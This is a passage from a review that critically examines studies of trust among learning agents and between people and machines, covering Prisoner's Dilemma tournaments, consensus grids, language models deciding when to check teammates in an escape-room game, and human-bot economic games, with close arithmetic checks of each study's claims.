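Chen and colleagues did remove trust in a third environment, a grid where harvested tiles yield little until they recover. Over 30 runs, agents with trust clashed less often than agents with the same learning method but no trust, had fewer tiles in recovery and left more of the resource at the end. But agents that harvested less would also produce all three results. Chen and colleagues describe the agents' returns as competitive, but their graphs for this environment show only the other three measures.

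### A tournament with delayed defectors

Emergent Trust Learning also had the highest success rate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against six opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one played Tit for Tat. Another cooperated for an initial phase and then defected, and the last did the reverse. Each game lasted 500 rounds, and agents started with no memory of earlier games. A game counted as a success if the player averaged more than 2.5 points per round.

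This measure is a poor test of resistance to betrayal. Suppose a delayed defector cooperates for 100 rounds and then always defects. Even a player who exploits it perfectly earns 5 points in each of those 100 rounds and 1 in each of the other 400, an average of 1.8, so every player fails, however well it handles the betrayal. The defector would have to cooperate for at least 188 rounds before any player could pass, and for at least 376 before Tit for Tat could. Chen and colleagues do not state how long the initial phase lasted.

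The random opponent may explain the lead over Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat averages 2.25 points against it, too few to pass, while a player that defects in more than two thirds of rounds passes. Defecting against a partner who never reacts is sensible, but any competent learner could discover this without a trust level, and the tournament did not include a competent learner that lacked one. However, Chen and colleagues report that their agent settled into mutual cooperation with Tit for Tat and gradually stopped cooperating with defectors, as a trust mechanism should.

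### Agreement without accurate trust

Trust can also help agents even when they often trust the wrong partners. Fung and colleagues showed this in 2022 with Trusted Consensus, in which agents try to agree on the value 1 despite faulty neighbours. They used grids of 9 and 16 agents and varied the share of reliable agents from 25 to 100 per cent. Up to 30 per cent of the reliable agents started with the wrong value. For each of 30 random seeds, they trained the agents for 20,000 episodes of 30 steps, then tested them for 2,000 episodes.

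Fung and colleagues compared the learners with two fixed systems. In one, every agent listened to all its neighbours. In the other, called the Oracle, every reliable agent knew which neighbours were reliable and listened only to those. The learners held the right value significantly more often than the agents that trusted everyone. They performed similarly on grids of up to 100 agents, and kept their advantage when faulty agents sent 0 or 1 at random.

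Yet the learners often ignored reliable neighbours, and trust between two agents was often one-sided. Their trust accuracy, the share of neighbours they marked correctly, was fairly low and fell as the share of reliable agents rose from 25 to 75 per cent.

Performance can improve anyway because trusting a faulty neighbour can do more harm than ignoring a reliable one. An agent that heeds a faulty neighbour may swap a right value for a wrong one and pass it on. An agent that already holds the right value loses nothing by ignoring a reliable neighbour, and may avoid a wrong value that the neighbour has picked up elsewhere. In the extreme case, every agent ignores all the others. If three quarters of the agents are reliable and all of these start with the right value, they keep it and the success rate is 100 per cent, even though their trust accuracy is only about a quarter.

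The learners did not become completely isolated. If 30 per cent of agents started with the wrong value, complete isolation would limit success to 70 per cent, but Fung and colleagues report that starting errors made little difference to the learners.

The reward may also have prevented many agents from learning whom to trust. An agent earns it only if all its neighbours hold 1, which a faulty neighbour never does. An agent with a faulty neighbour therefore loses a point at every step, whatever it does. With 16 agents, half of them faulty, this applies to about nine in ten reliable agents. Distrusting the faulty neighbour does not change their reward, so they may end up marking neighbours almost at random.

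Even marking neighbours at random would help a little. Consider an agent that holds 1 and has three reliable neighbours that also hold 1 and one faulty neighbour. If it listens to all four, it has a 20 per cent chance of picking the wrong value at the next step. If it listens to each with a probability of one half, the chance is about 15 per cent. Fung and colleagues did not test agents that marked neighbours at random or ignored them all. Their results show that listening to fewer neighbours works better than listening to all of them when some are faulty, but the agents may not have learned which ones to listen to.

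### Reports from other agents

An agent can also ask others about a partner it hardly knows. TRAVOS, a 2006 system whose name stands for Trust and Reputation model for Agent-based Virtual OrganisationS, combines an agent's own experience with such reports and gives less weight to unreliable sources. Babashov and Gini (2026), in *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, tested a similar method. Their agent calculates

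own estimate = (partner's cooperative acts + 1) ÷ (all partner's acts + 2)

trust = (1 − β) × own estimate + β × reported estimate

The reported estimate is an average of the reports, weighted by the credibility of each witness. The weight β is larger when the agent has little experience of its own.

Suppose a partner has cooperated in three rounds out of four, and the agent's own estimate of trust is 0.67. A witness with a credibility of 0.8 reports a trust level of 0.9, and another with a credibility of 0.2 reports 0.2. Weighted by credibility, the reports average 0.76. Combining this with the agent's own estimate, using a β of 0.5, gives a trust level of 0.71. If the more credible witness lies and reports 0.1, trust drops to 0.39. If instead the less credible witness lies and reports 0.8, trust rises only to 0.77. Reports are therefore most dangerous when the agent has little experience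 of the partner and has misjudged the witness.

Babashov and Gini ran five kinds of agent against 47 strategies in 25-round games, using five random seeds. Two players who cooperated throughout would earn 75 points each. The last column covers probing opponents, which defect to find out how much defection goes unpunished.

| Agent | Average score | Score against probing opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience and reports (TRAVOS-like) | 63.3 | 50.4 |
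| Reports only | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| Own experience only | 61.4 | 33.2 |
| Infers the partner's type from its behaviour | 53.6 | 34.8 |
| Sends false reports | 45.2 | 46.8 |

Reports helped mainly against the probing opponents. One of these, Prober, defects once, cooperates twice, and then defects for the rest of the game if the other player cooperated in rounds two and three. An agent that knows Prober's reputation doesn't have to lose points to learn how it plays. The published averages imply that only 5 of the 47 opponents were of this kind, and that these 5 account for about 95 per cent of the lead that agents with reports had over agents with only their own experience. Across all opponents, the lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.69 before correction for multiple tests). The test could miss a real difference, because it treats the agents' scores as independent even though the agents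 faced the same opponents.

The agents in the top two rows have identical average scores against all five types of opponent, although one uses both its own experience and reports, while the other uses only reports. Either the experience never affected the scores, or both versions were running the same rule. In either case, the tournament cannot show whether combining experience with reports is better than relying on reports alone.

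It is also weak evidence about false reports. The agent that sends them scores lowest, and Babashov and Gini attribute this to its defensive play. They give no separate score for honest agents that believed a lie, so the harm to those agents is unknown.

One problem is that the game is Chicken rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players defect, each loses a point, but a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. If the partner will cooperate with probability *p*, whatever the agent does, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns 6*p* − 1, so in a single round cooperating is better only when *p* is below one third. The more an agent trusts its partner, the more reason it has to defect. An agent that responds to distrust by defecting, as it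 would under most trust mechanisms, earns less here than it would by cooperating.

The agents also learn the value of each action by reinforcement, and some versions add a planner that simulates future rounds. Babashov and Gini acknowledge that they did not test the learner without trust, so it is unclear how much of any score came from trust.

### Language models that pay to check

In the escape-room experiment with language models, Chen treats each skipped check as a bet on the player's teammates. Each player starts a game with four coins and keeps any unspent coins if it escapes alive, so skipping a check saves a coin but risks a fatal wrong password. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 0.6 checks per game with a teammate that was always right and 2.8 with one that had failed only in the first game. If the model had checked less only because it had learned that checking is expensive, its teammate's record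 should not have mattered.

Chen scored the models by the average number of coins a player kept, both with the reliable teammate and in five scenarios where the teammate failed one, two or three times in a series of 11 games. The last three columns of the table combine the five scenarios with failures.

| Model | Score with reliable teammate | Scores with failures | Checks per game | Players surviving | Deaths because nobody submitted a password |
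|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.80 | 2.60–3.26 | 1.9 | 84.4% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.39 | 2.35–2.98 | 2.7 | 83.6% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.08 | 2.40–2.86 | 2.8 | 83.4% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.44 | 2.09–2.54 | 2.9 | 74.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.79 | 1.86–2.57 | 3.3 | 74.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.69–1.17 | 5.6 | 43.8% | 99% |

GPT-5.1 cut its checks on a reliable teammate by 85 per cent, the most of any model, and won all five scenarios in which teammates failed. It beat Claude Opus mostly by spending fewer coins on checks. Players running on the two models survived about equally often, but the three GPT-5.1 players together made 0.84 fewer checks per game, or 0.28 each. Because players who died kept nothing, this saved an average of about 0.24 coins per player, nearly all of the 0.26 gap between the models' average scores.

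Gemini Flash, which hardly reduced its checks when a teammate was reliable, came last every time. Its caution prevented mistakes. Wrong passwords killed about 0.6 per cent of its players per game, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5.1. But 56 per cent of its players died because nobody submitted a password, compared with 11 per cent for GPT-5.1. A random player dies in every round without a submission, and Flash's caution might have helped it if this penalty were less severe.

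Forming trust does not fully explain the ranking. GPT-5.4 mini reduced its checks by only 41 per cent, yet it outscored both Claude models when the teammate was reliable, probably because it already checked little. Gemini Pro reduced its checks by 76 per cent and almost matched GPT-5.1 when the teammate was reliable, but it came second to last in four of the five scenarios with failures. Comparing each model's score with and without memory of earlier games would have tested more directly whether learning to trust improves the score. Chen reports the number of checks for the versions without memory, but not their scores.

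The timing of a teammate's failures affected how the models distributed their checks. Claude Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at a teammate that failed in the first two games, and 24 per cent at one that failed in games one and five, about the same share as after a single failure. For Opus, the shares were 53 and 37 per cent. The total number of checks was nearly the same in both cases. Chen suggests that the models, which carry a summary of events from game to game, form a firm belief that the teammate is unreliable after two failures in a row.

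Part of the difference arises because the second failure comes later in the spread-out schedule, so both failures are on record in fewer games. After adjusting for this, a model that only counted failures would direct about 46 per cent of its checks at the teammate in Sonnet's case and 43 per cent in Opus's. Opus is fairly close to its figure, while Sonnet is far below its own. A running average would not reproduce Sonnet's behaviour either, because it gives more weight to the more recent failure. There were ten runs per schedule, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone bases a model of trust on it.

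### When trust is part of the environment

In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu build trust into the environment instead of the agent. Their trust equation changes what agents earn, and general-purpose learning algorithms have to adapt to those changes. Five of the 20 environments focus on trust. In one, two agents start after a crisis and have 150 steps to restore trust to 90 per cent of its maximum. In another, agents trade in a market where all reputations are public.

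Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms. ISAC, in which each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards, did best in the trust environments. It earned 7.7 per cent more (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 13.1) than COMA, the best algorithm with centralised training. In centralised training, agents pool information while they learn but act separately afterwards. It did better in the environments where the relationship between agents is fixed. Pant and Yu infer that pooling information is a disadvantage when agents' actions change that relationship.

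But ISAC and COMA differ in more than whether they pool information. MASAC, the algorithm underlying Trust-MARL, is a closer match for ISAC because it is the same type of learner with centralised training. In the appendix, ISAC's average returns were about 20 per cent higher than MASAC's in the trust environments and about 65 per cent higher in those with fixed relationships. In this comparison, the advantage of learning separately is not specific to trust.

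A simple reciprocal strategy, a version of Tit for Tat that copies the partner's last level of cooperation, outscored more than half of the learning algorithms in the trust environments, with an average of 44,762. ISAC averaged 65,496, while several algorithms did worse than a player that chose its level of cooperation at random. A reference policy that Pant and Yu calculated from the trust equations averaged 67,760, but over only four of the five environments, so it is unclear how close ISAC came to it.

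Pant and Yu also varied how much agents' rewards took their partners into account. One version adds a share of the partner's payoff to the agent's own, much like a fixed cooperation weight. They attribute a median of 24 per cent of the return in the trust environments to this addition. Part of that figure probably comes from the way the reward is calculated. If two agents earn 100 each and the new reward includes half of the partner's payoff, each agent's return rises to 150 and the addition accounts for a third of it, even though neither agent has changed its behaviour.

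Adding the partner's payoff lowered the return for 5 of 287 combinations of algorithm and environment, all in the trust environments. In a bargaining environment, MASAC ended with negative returns in three of seven runs when agents were rewarded only for their own payoffs, but earned about 24,000 when they shared payoffs. Including a partner's payoff can therefore raise or lower returns, depending on the learning algorithm. Trust operates in all these comparisons, so they cannot show what it contributes.

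### Which comparisons the studies include

Only Fung and colleagues include a fixed trust level as a comparison, and they set it at its maximum instead of looking for the best value.

| Study | Same agent without trust | Fixed trust | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent Trust Learning, grid | Yes | No | No |
| Emergent Trust Learning, tower and tournament | No, only simpler learners or fixed strategies | No | No |
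| Trusted Consensus | Yes, agents that heed everyone | Yes, at the maximum only | Yes, the Oracle |
| Repeated games with reports | No | No | No |
| Escape room with language models | Partly, without memory and for checks only | No | No |
| Coopetition games with trust | No | No | Partly, a policy calculated from the trust equations |

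## Evidence from people cooperating repeatedly with machines

A programmer who catches a coding assistant in several mistakes starts to check its work, then checks less once it has been right for a while. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) use an example like this in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* to illustrate the view that people update their trust based on what a partner does. If that view is right, prior beliefs about machines should matter less as people gain experience. Experiments with repeated economic games support this only in part. In some, an early preference for human partners disappears within ten rounds, while in others people still treat partners worse after fifty rounds if they believe them to be machines.

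### How a learning machine gets people to cooperate

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms for repeated two-player games. S++, which performed best overall, chooses among 13 strategies, which they call experts. Ten of these propose a way to share the gains, and five of those ten also punish a partner who deviates from it. The rest include a cautious strategy that limits losses and a simple learner.

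S++ adapts to its partner without a trust level. It keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It rules out experts that cannot reach that level, follows one of the others for several rounds, and then moves the level towards the average payoff in those rounds. Pan and colleagues use the same kind of running average for trust, but theirs tracks how the partner behaves, while the aspiration level tracks what S++ earns. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, a player averages 3 points per round either by cooperating with a partner who always cooperates or by always defecting against one who cooperates half the time. The aspiration level would settle at 3 in both cases, although the first partner cooperates twice as often.

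S++ soon learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but it did much worse with people. Across four games, S++ and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

Crandall and colleagues then let players exchange messages from a fixed list before each round. They extended S++ into S#, which announces the plan of the expert it is following and favours experts that fit its partner's latest proposal. In their final study, 66 people played three games with each other and with S#, without knowing which kind of partner they had. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both among people and between people and S#. S# without messages is identical to S++, so comparing S# with and without them isolates the effect of communication. Sending messages also raised the earnings of an early version that ignored the replies,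 when it played a block-sharing game with people.

S# sent more threats than people did and less praise, but participants could not reliably tell it from a person. It usually did what it had announced and rarely broke off cooperation once both sides had cooperated for a few rounds. Many people did break off, and nearly always earned less as a result. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have cooperated almost as often as pairs of S# if they had been equally loyal and honest, assuming nothing else about their play changed. The experiment shows that a machine can win people's cooperation by being predictable and stating its plans, without estimating how much it can trust them.

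### Whether the label fades with experience

In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues examined what happens when people think they know whether their partner is a person or a machine. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with either another person or S++. About half were told correctly which one they were playing with, and the others were told the opposite.

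People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the bot S++ and 41 per cent with a human partner. The difference arose mostly because cooperation between people declined during the game. But people cooperated about 10 percentage points less with a partner they believed to be a bot, which cancelled S++'s advantage when they were told what it was. What people were told about their partner had no detectable effect on their first choice. It affected their choices in rounds two and three, even after allowing for the partner's earlier choices, and the gap lasted for the rest of the 50 rounds. Telling another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human made no difference.

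Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people did not overcome their prejudice despite the bots' cooperative behaviour. However, S++ reacts to its partner, so the disclosed bots may have behaved differently from the disguised ones. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. The level fell during the game, and fell further when people knew they were playing with a bot, because those people defected more. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. People who began warily may therefore have ended up with a less cooperative partner, in which case their continued defection was partly a response to the bot's behaviour. The analysis of all 50 rounds does not adjust for the partner's earlier choices, so it cannot separate lasting prejudice from a cycle in which each player's defection made the other less likely to cooperate.

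Scripted partners remove this feedback. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners labelled as human or AI. A program made each partner reciprocate with a fixed probability of 25, 50 or 75 per cent. At first, people invested equally often in partners with either label, but over time they invested more often in those labelled AI. They were also less likely to stop investing in those partners after a loss.

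Tan and colleagues fitted a learning model with separate update rates for good and bad outcomes. The rate for good outcomes did not differ between the labels, but the rate for bad outcomes was lower for the AI label. Lee and See described the opposite pattern, in which people gave up on automated aids faster than on human ones.

The effect on calibration depends on how the rates after good and bad outcomes compare, as it does with the two gains in Guo and Yang's Beta model. Trust in a partner who reciprocates half the time settles at about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the rate after bad outcomes is twice the rate after good ones, and at about 0.67 if it is half. Reacting less to an AI's failures could therefore correct a negativity bias or produce overtrust.

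People's investments suggest that they were both more forgiving and less discriminating with AI. Investment in partners labelled human fell faster when those partners reciprocated less often. For partners labelled AI, the probability of reciprocation had no significant effect on how investment changed over time. In the fitted model, people's choices were also more random when they played with AI.

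### Human players labelled as AI

Experience did not clearly reduce the effect of a label in a much larger study of bargaining. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played in groups of three that divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value as the seconds passed. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human, and nobody saw their own label.

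In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, compared with £0.879 for those labelled human. About 71 per cent of the gap arose because the supposed AIs received less in the agreements they joined. The rest arose because the other two players left them out more often. The gap was nearly the same whether the AI was described as acting on a person's behalf (£0.148) or independently (£0.160).

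The gap narrowed by an estimated 0.4 pence per round, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.295; 95 per cent interval from a narrowing of 1.2 pence to a widening of 0.4). A simple trust model would predict faster change. If the whole gap came from lower initial trust in players labelled AI, both groups behaved alike, and everyone updated their trust once per round at the slow rate of 0.1, the gap would shrink by a tenth each round. For a gap of this average size, that is about 1.6 pence per round, which lies outside the interval.

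Trust may matter little in this game. An agreement became final after ten seconds, so players did not have to rely on a partner's good behaviour for long. They may have offered a supposed AI less because they expected it to accept less, or because they thought it deserved less. Neither belief has to change when the partner behaves well. The players labelled AI may also have adapted to poor offers by settling for smaller shares, which would have confirmed the low expectations.

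Opening offers give some evidence that how players were treated during the game affected their later behaviour. Over the ten rounds, players labelled human came to favour human opponents by about half a point more, while players labelled AI showed no such increase. Players didn't know their own labels, so the difference presumably came from the opponents they faced or from how those opponents treated them.

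### Learning whom to choose

People can sometimes learn to prefer machines if they can tell which partners are machines. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 975 people. In each round, a selector received 10 points. The selector could ask two candidates a question and read their answers before either keeping the points or investing them in one candidate. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return.

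In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. Selectors met a new pair of candidates every round, so they could learn about bots or people in general but could not build a relationship with an individual. The bots answered each question without information about earlier rounds, so they did not update any trust level or change their behaviour in response to past treatment.

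In one study, icons showed which candidates were bots. The bots returned about 19 points and the human candidates about 12, but selectors preferred people at first and later changed their minds.

| Part of the game | Rounds in which selectors chose a person | Rounds in which selectors chose a bot |
|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 53% | 36% |
| Second half of ten rounds | 39% | 54% |

Because pairing was random, selectors had no bot to choose in about 22 per cent of rounds. In the second half, they therefore chose a bot in roughly 70 per cent of the rounds where one was available. A further study with 18 rounds found the same reversal.

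Selectors' early preference for people did not come from lower expectations of the bots. In the first two rounds, they expected bots to return 13.7 points and people 12.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. A trust level based only on a partner's expected behaviour would not have predicted these choices. To gain people's cooperation, an agent may have to overcome a reluctance to deal with machines as well as any doubts about its reliability.

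When Jiang and colleagues hid the candidates' identities, selectors chose people in 45 per cent of rounds and bots in 41 per cent. Selectors could have told the two apart by the length of their answers, which averaged 120 characters for bots and 48 for people. Choosing the longer answer would have picked a bot in 95 per cent of the rounds that included one. But selectors expected similar returns from both, 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people. Bots actually returned 19.1 points and people 11.4.

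These mistaken expectations guided their choices. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two studies, reports that each additional point of expected return raised the odds of choosing a candidate by about 38 per cent. After accounting for expected return, whether the candidate was really a bot had no detectable effect.

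To explain the errors, Jiang and colleagues fitted a running average that moves a selector's expectation part of the way towards what the chosen candidate returned. A surprise from one kind of partner can also change expectations of the other kind, at a separate rate. Suppose a selector expects 13 points from everybody and a bot returns 19. If this changes expectations of bots at a rate of 0.2 and expectations of people at a rate of 0.1, the selector will then expect 14.2 points from bots and 13.6 from people. When selectors could see the icons, disappointing returns from people hardly affected what they expected of bots. Without the icons, a model with a single expectation for all partners predicted selectors' beliefs about as well as one with separate expectations.

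This confusion is only part of the explanation. Selectors who could not tell bots from people should eventually have expected about 15 points from everyone, the average of what bots and people returned. They actually expected about 13, perhaps because nine rounds were too few. In the second half of the 18-round study, selectors who had no icons chose bots more often than people (50 versus 41 per cent). But they also kept their points more often than before, especially if their expectations had been inaccurate.

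At the end of each round, selectors saw what both candidates would have returned, so they could learn about a partner without trusting it, as in the Q-learning trust game. Without this feedback, the early preference for people could have lasted much longer.

These bots also kept returning generous amounts no matter how people treated them, unlike S++, which came to expect less from wary partners. This may be why people overcame their initial reluctance with these bots but not in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues. If so, a machine that quickly stops cooperating with people who distrust it may prevent them from learning that their distrust was mistaken.

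### When people see only the group's total

A label may matter little when people cannot connect it to anyone's behaviour. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested this with 236 people, in groups of three people and one scripted bot labelled either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned only 0.375 tokens to its contributor. But if everyone contributed everything, each player would finish the round with 150.

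One kind of bot always contributed everything, another contributed nothing, and the third matched the group's average contribution from the previous round. The third bot's behaviour was conditional but involved no trust level. Players saw only the group's total contribution.

Average contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40. People in groups with an "AI" contributed 0.4 tokens less than people in other groups, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. Previous contributions were a better predictor of what people gave. People contributed about 1.4 tokens more if their partners had contributed 10 tokens more in the previous round, and about 2.8 tokens more if they had contributed 10 more themselves.

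The test accounted for repeated choices by the same person, but not for the three people in a group reacting to one another. If accounting for this raised the standard error by about 40 per cent, the test could no longer rule out a 5-token difference. The data still make a large effect of the label unlikely.

The bot's strategy had no significant effect either, but this result is hard to interpret. The analysis controls for the other players' previous contributions, including the bot's, which removes the main route by which a generous or selfish bot could influence people. The raw averages for the three strategies were also similar, perhaps because two other people's contributions masked what the bot did. Players could learn how much to trust the group as a whole, but not the bot in particular.

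### Trust ratings and contributions

After the games, participants rated how much they had trusted their group. Those who reported more trust had contributed more, by an estimated 3.7 tokens per unit of trust (p = 0.046). Among people whose group included a supposed AI, trust in the AI was more strongly associated with contributions, at 7.3 tokens per unit (p = 0.006).

These figures do not show that trust made people contribute. Members of a generous group had good reason both to contribute and to report trust afterwards. People who had contributed a lot may also have justified it to themselves by judging the others trustworthy. To find out whether trust came first, researchers would have to measure it before each contribution or change it experimentally, for example by giving some players a favourable report about a partner.

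People who were more accepting of AI in general, however, contributed less, by 5.8 tokens per unit of acceptance (p = 0.001). Mutzner and colleagues write that aversion to algorithms can reduce contributions, but this association is in the opposite direction. A general attitude to AI and trust in a particular AI partner may therefore have different effects, and combining them in one questionnaire could obscure both.

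### The missing comparison

None of the artificial partners in these experiments had a trust level, so none of the experiments compares a machine that updates its trust in people with one whose trust stays fixed.

| Study | How the artificial partner behaved | How people's treatment of supposed machines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Crandall and colleagues | Conditionally, with a learned aspiration level | Not applicable, as identities were hidden |
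| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Conditionally, with a learned aspiration level | Cooperation stayed lower than with supposed humans |
| Tan and colleagues | Neither conditionally nor with trust, as it reciprocated at fixed odds | Investment became higher than in supposed humans |
| Jiang and colleagues | No trust level and no memory of earlier rounds | With identities shown, avoidance turned into preference |
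| Mutzner and colleagues | Conditionally in one version, fixed in the other two | No detectable difference from supposed humans |
| Godazgar and colleagues | No artificial partner, as people made every decision | The disadvantage showed no clear change |

The robot that cleared a table and the assistant that adapted its advice responded to changes in the person's trust in them, but did not estimate how far they could trust the person.

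A direct test could have people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three versions of an agent, one that updates its trust in them, one with well-tuned fixed trust, and one without trust. S# would be a useful fourth agent because it already cooperates well with people by announcing its plans. Researchers would need to tell some participants that they were playing with a machine and ask all of them to rate their trust during the game. They could then see whether an agent that lowers its trust in wary people protects itself from exploitation or only gives those people another reason to defect.
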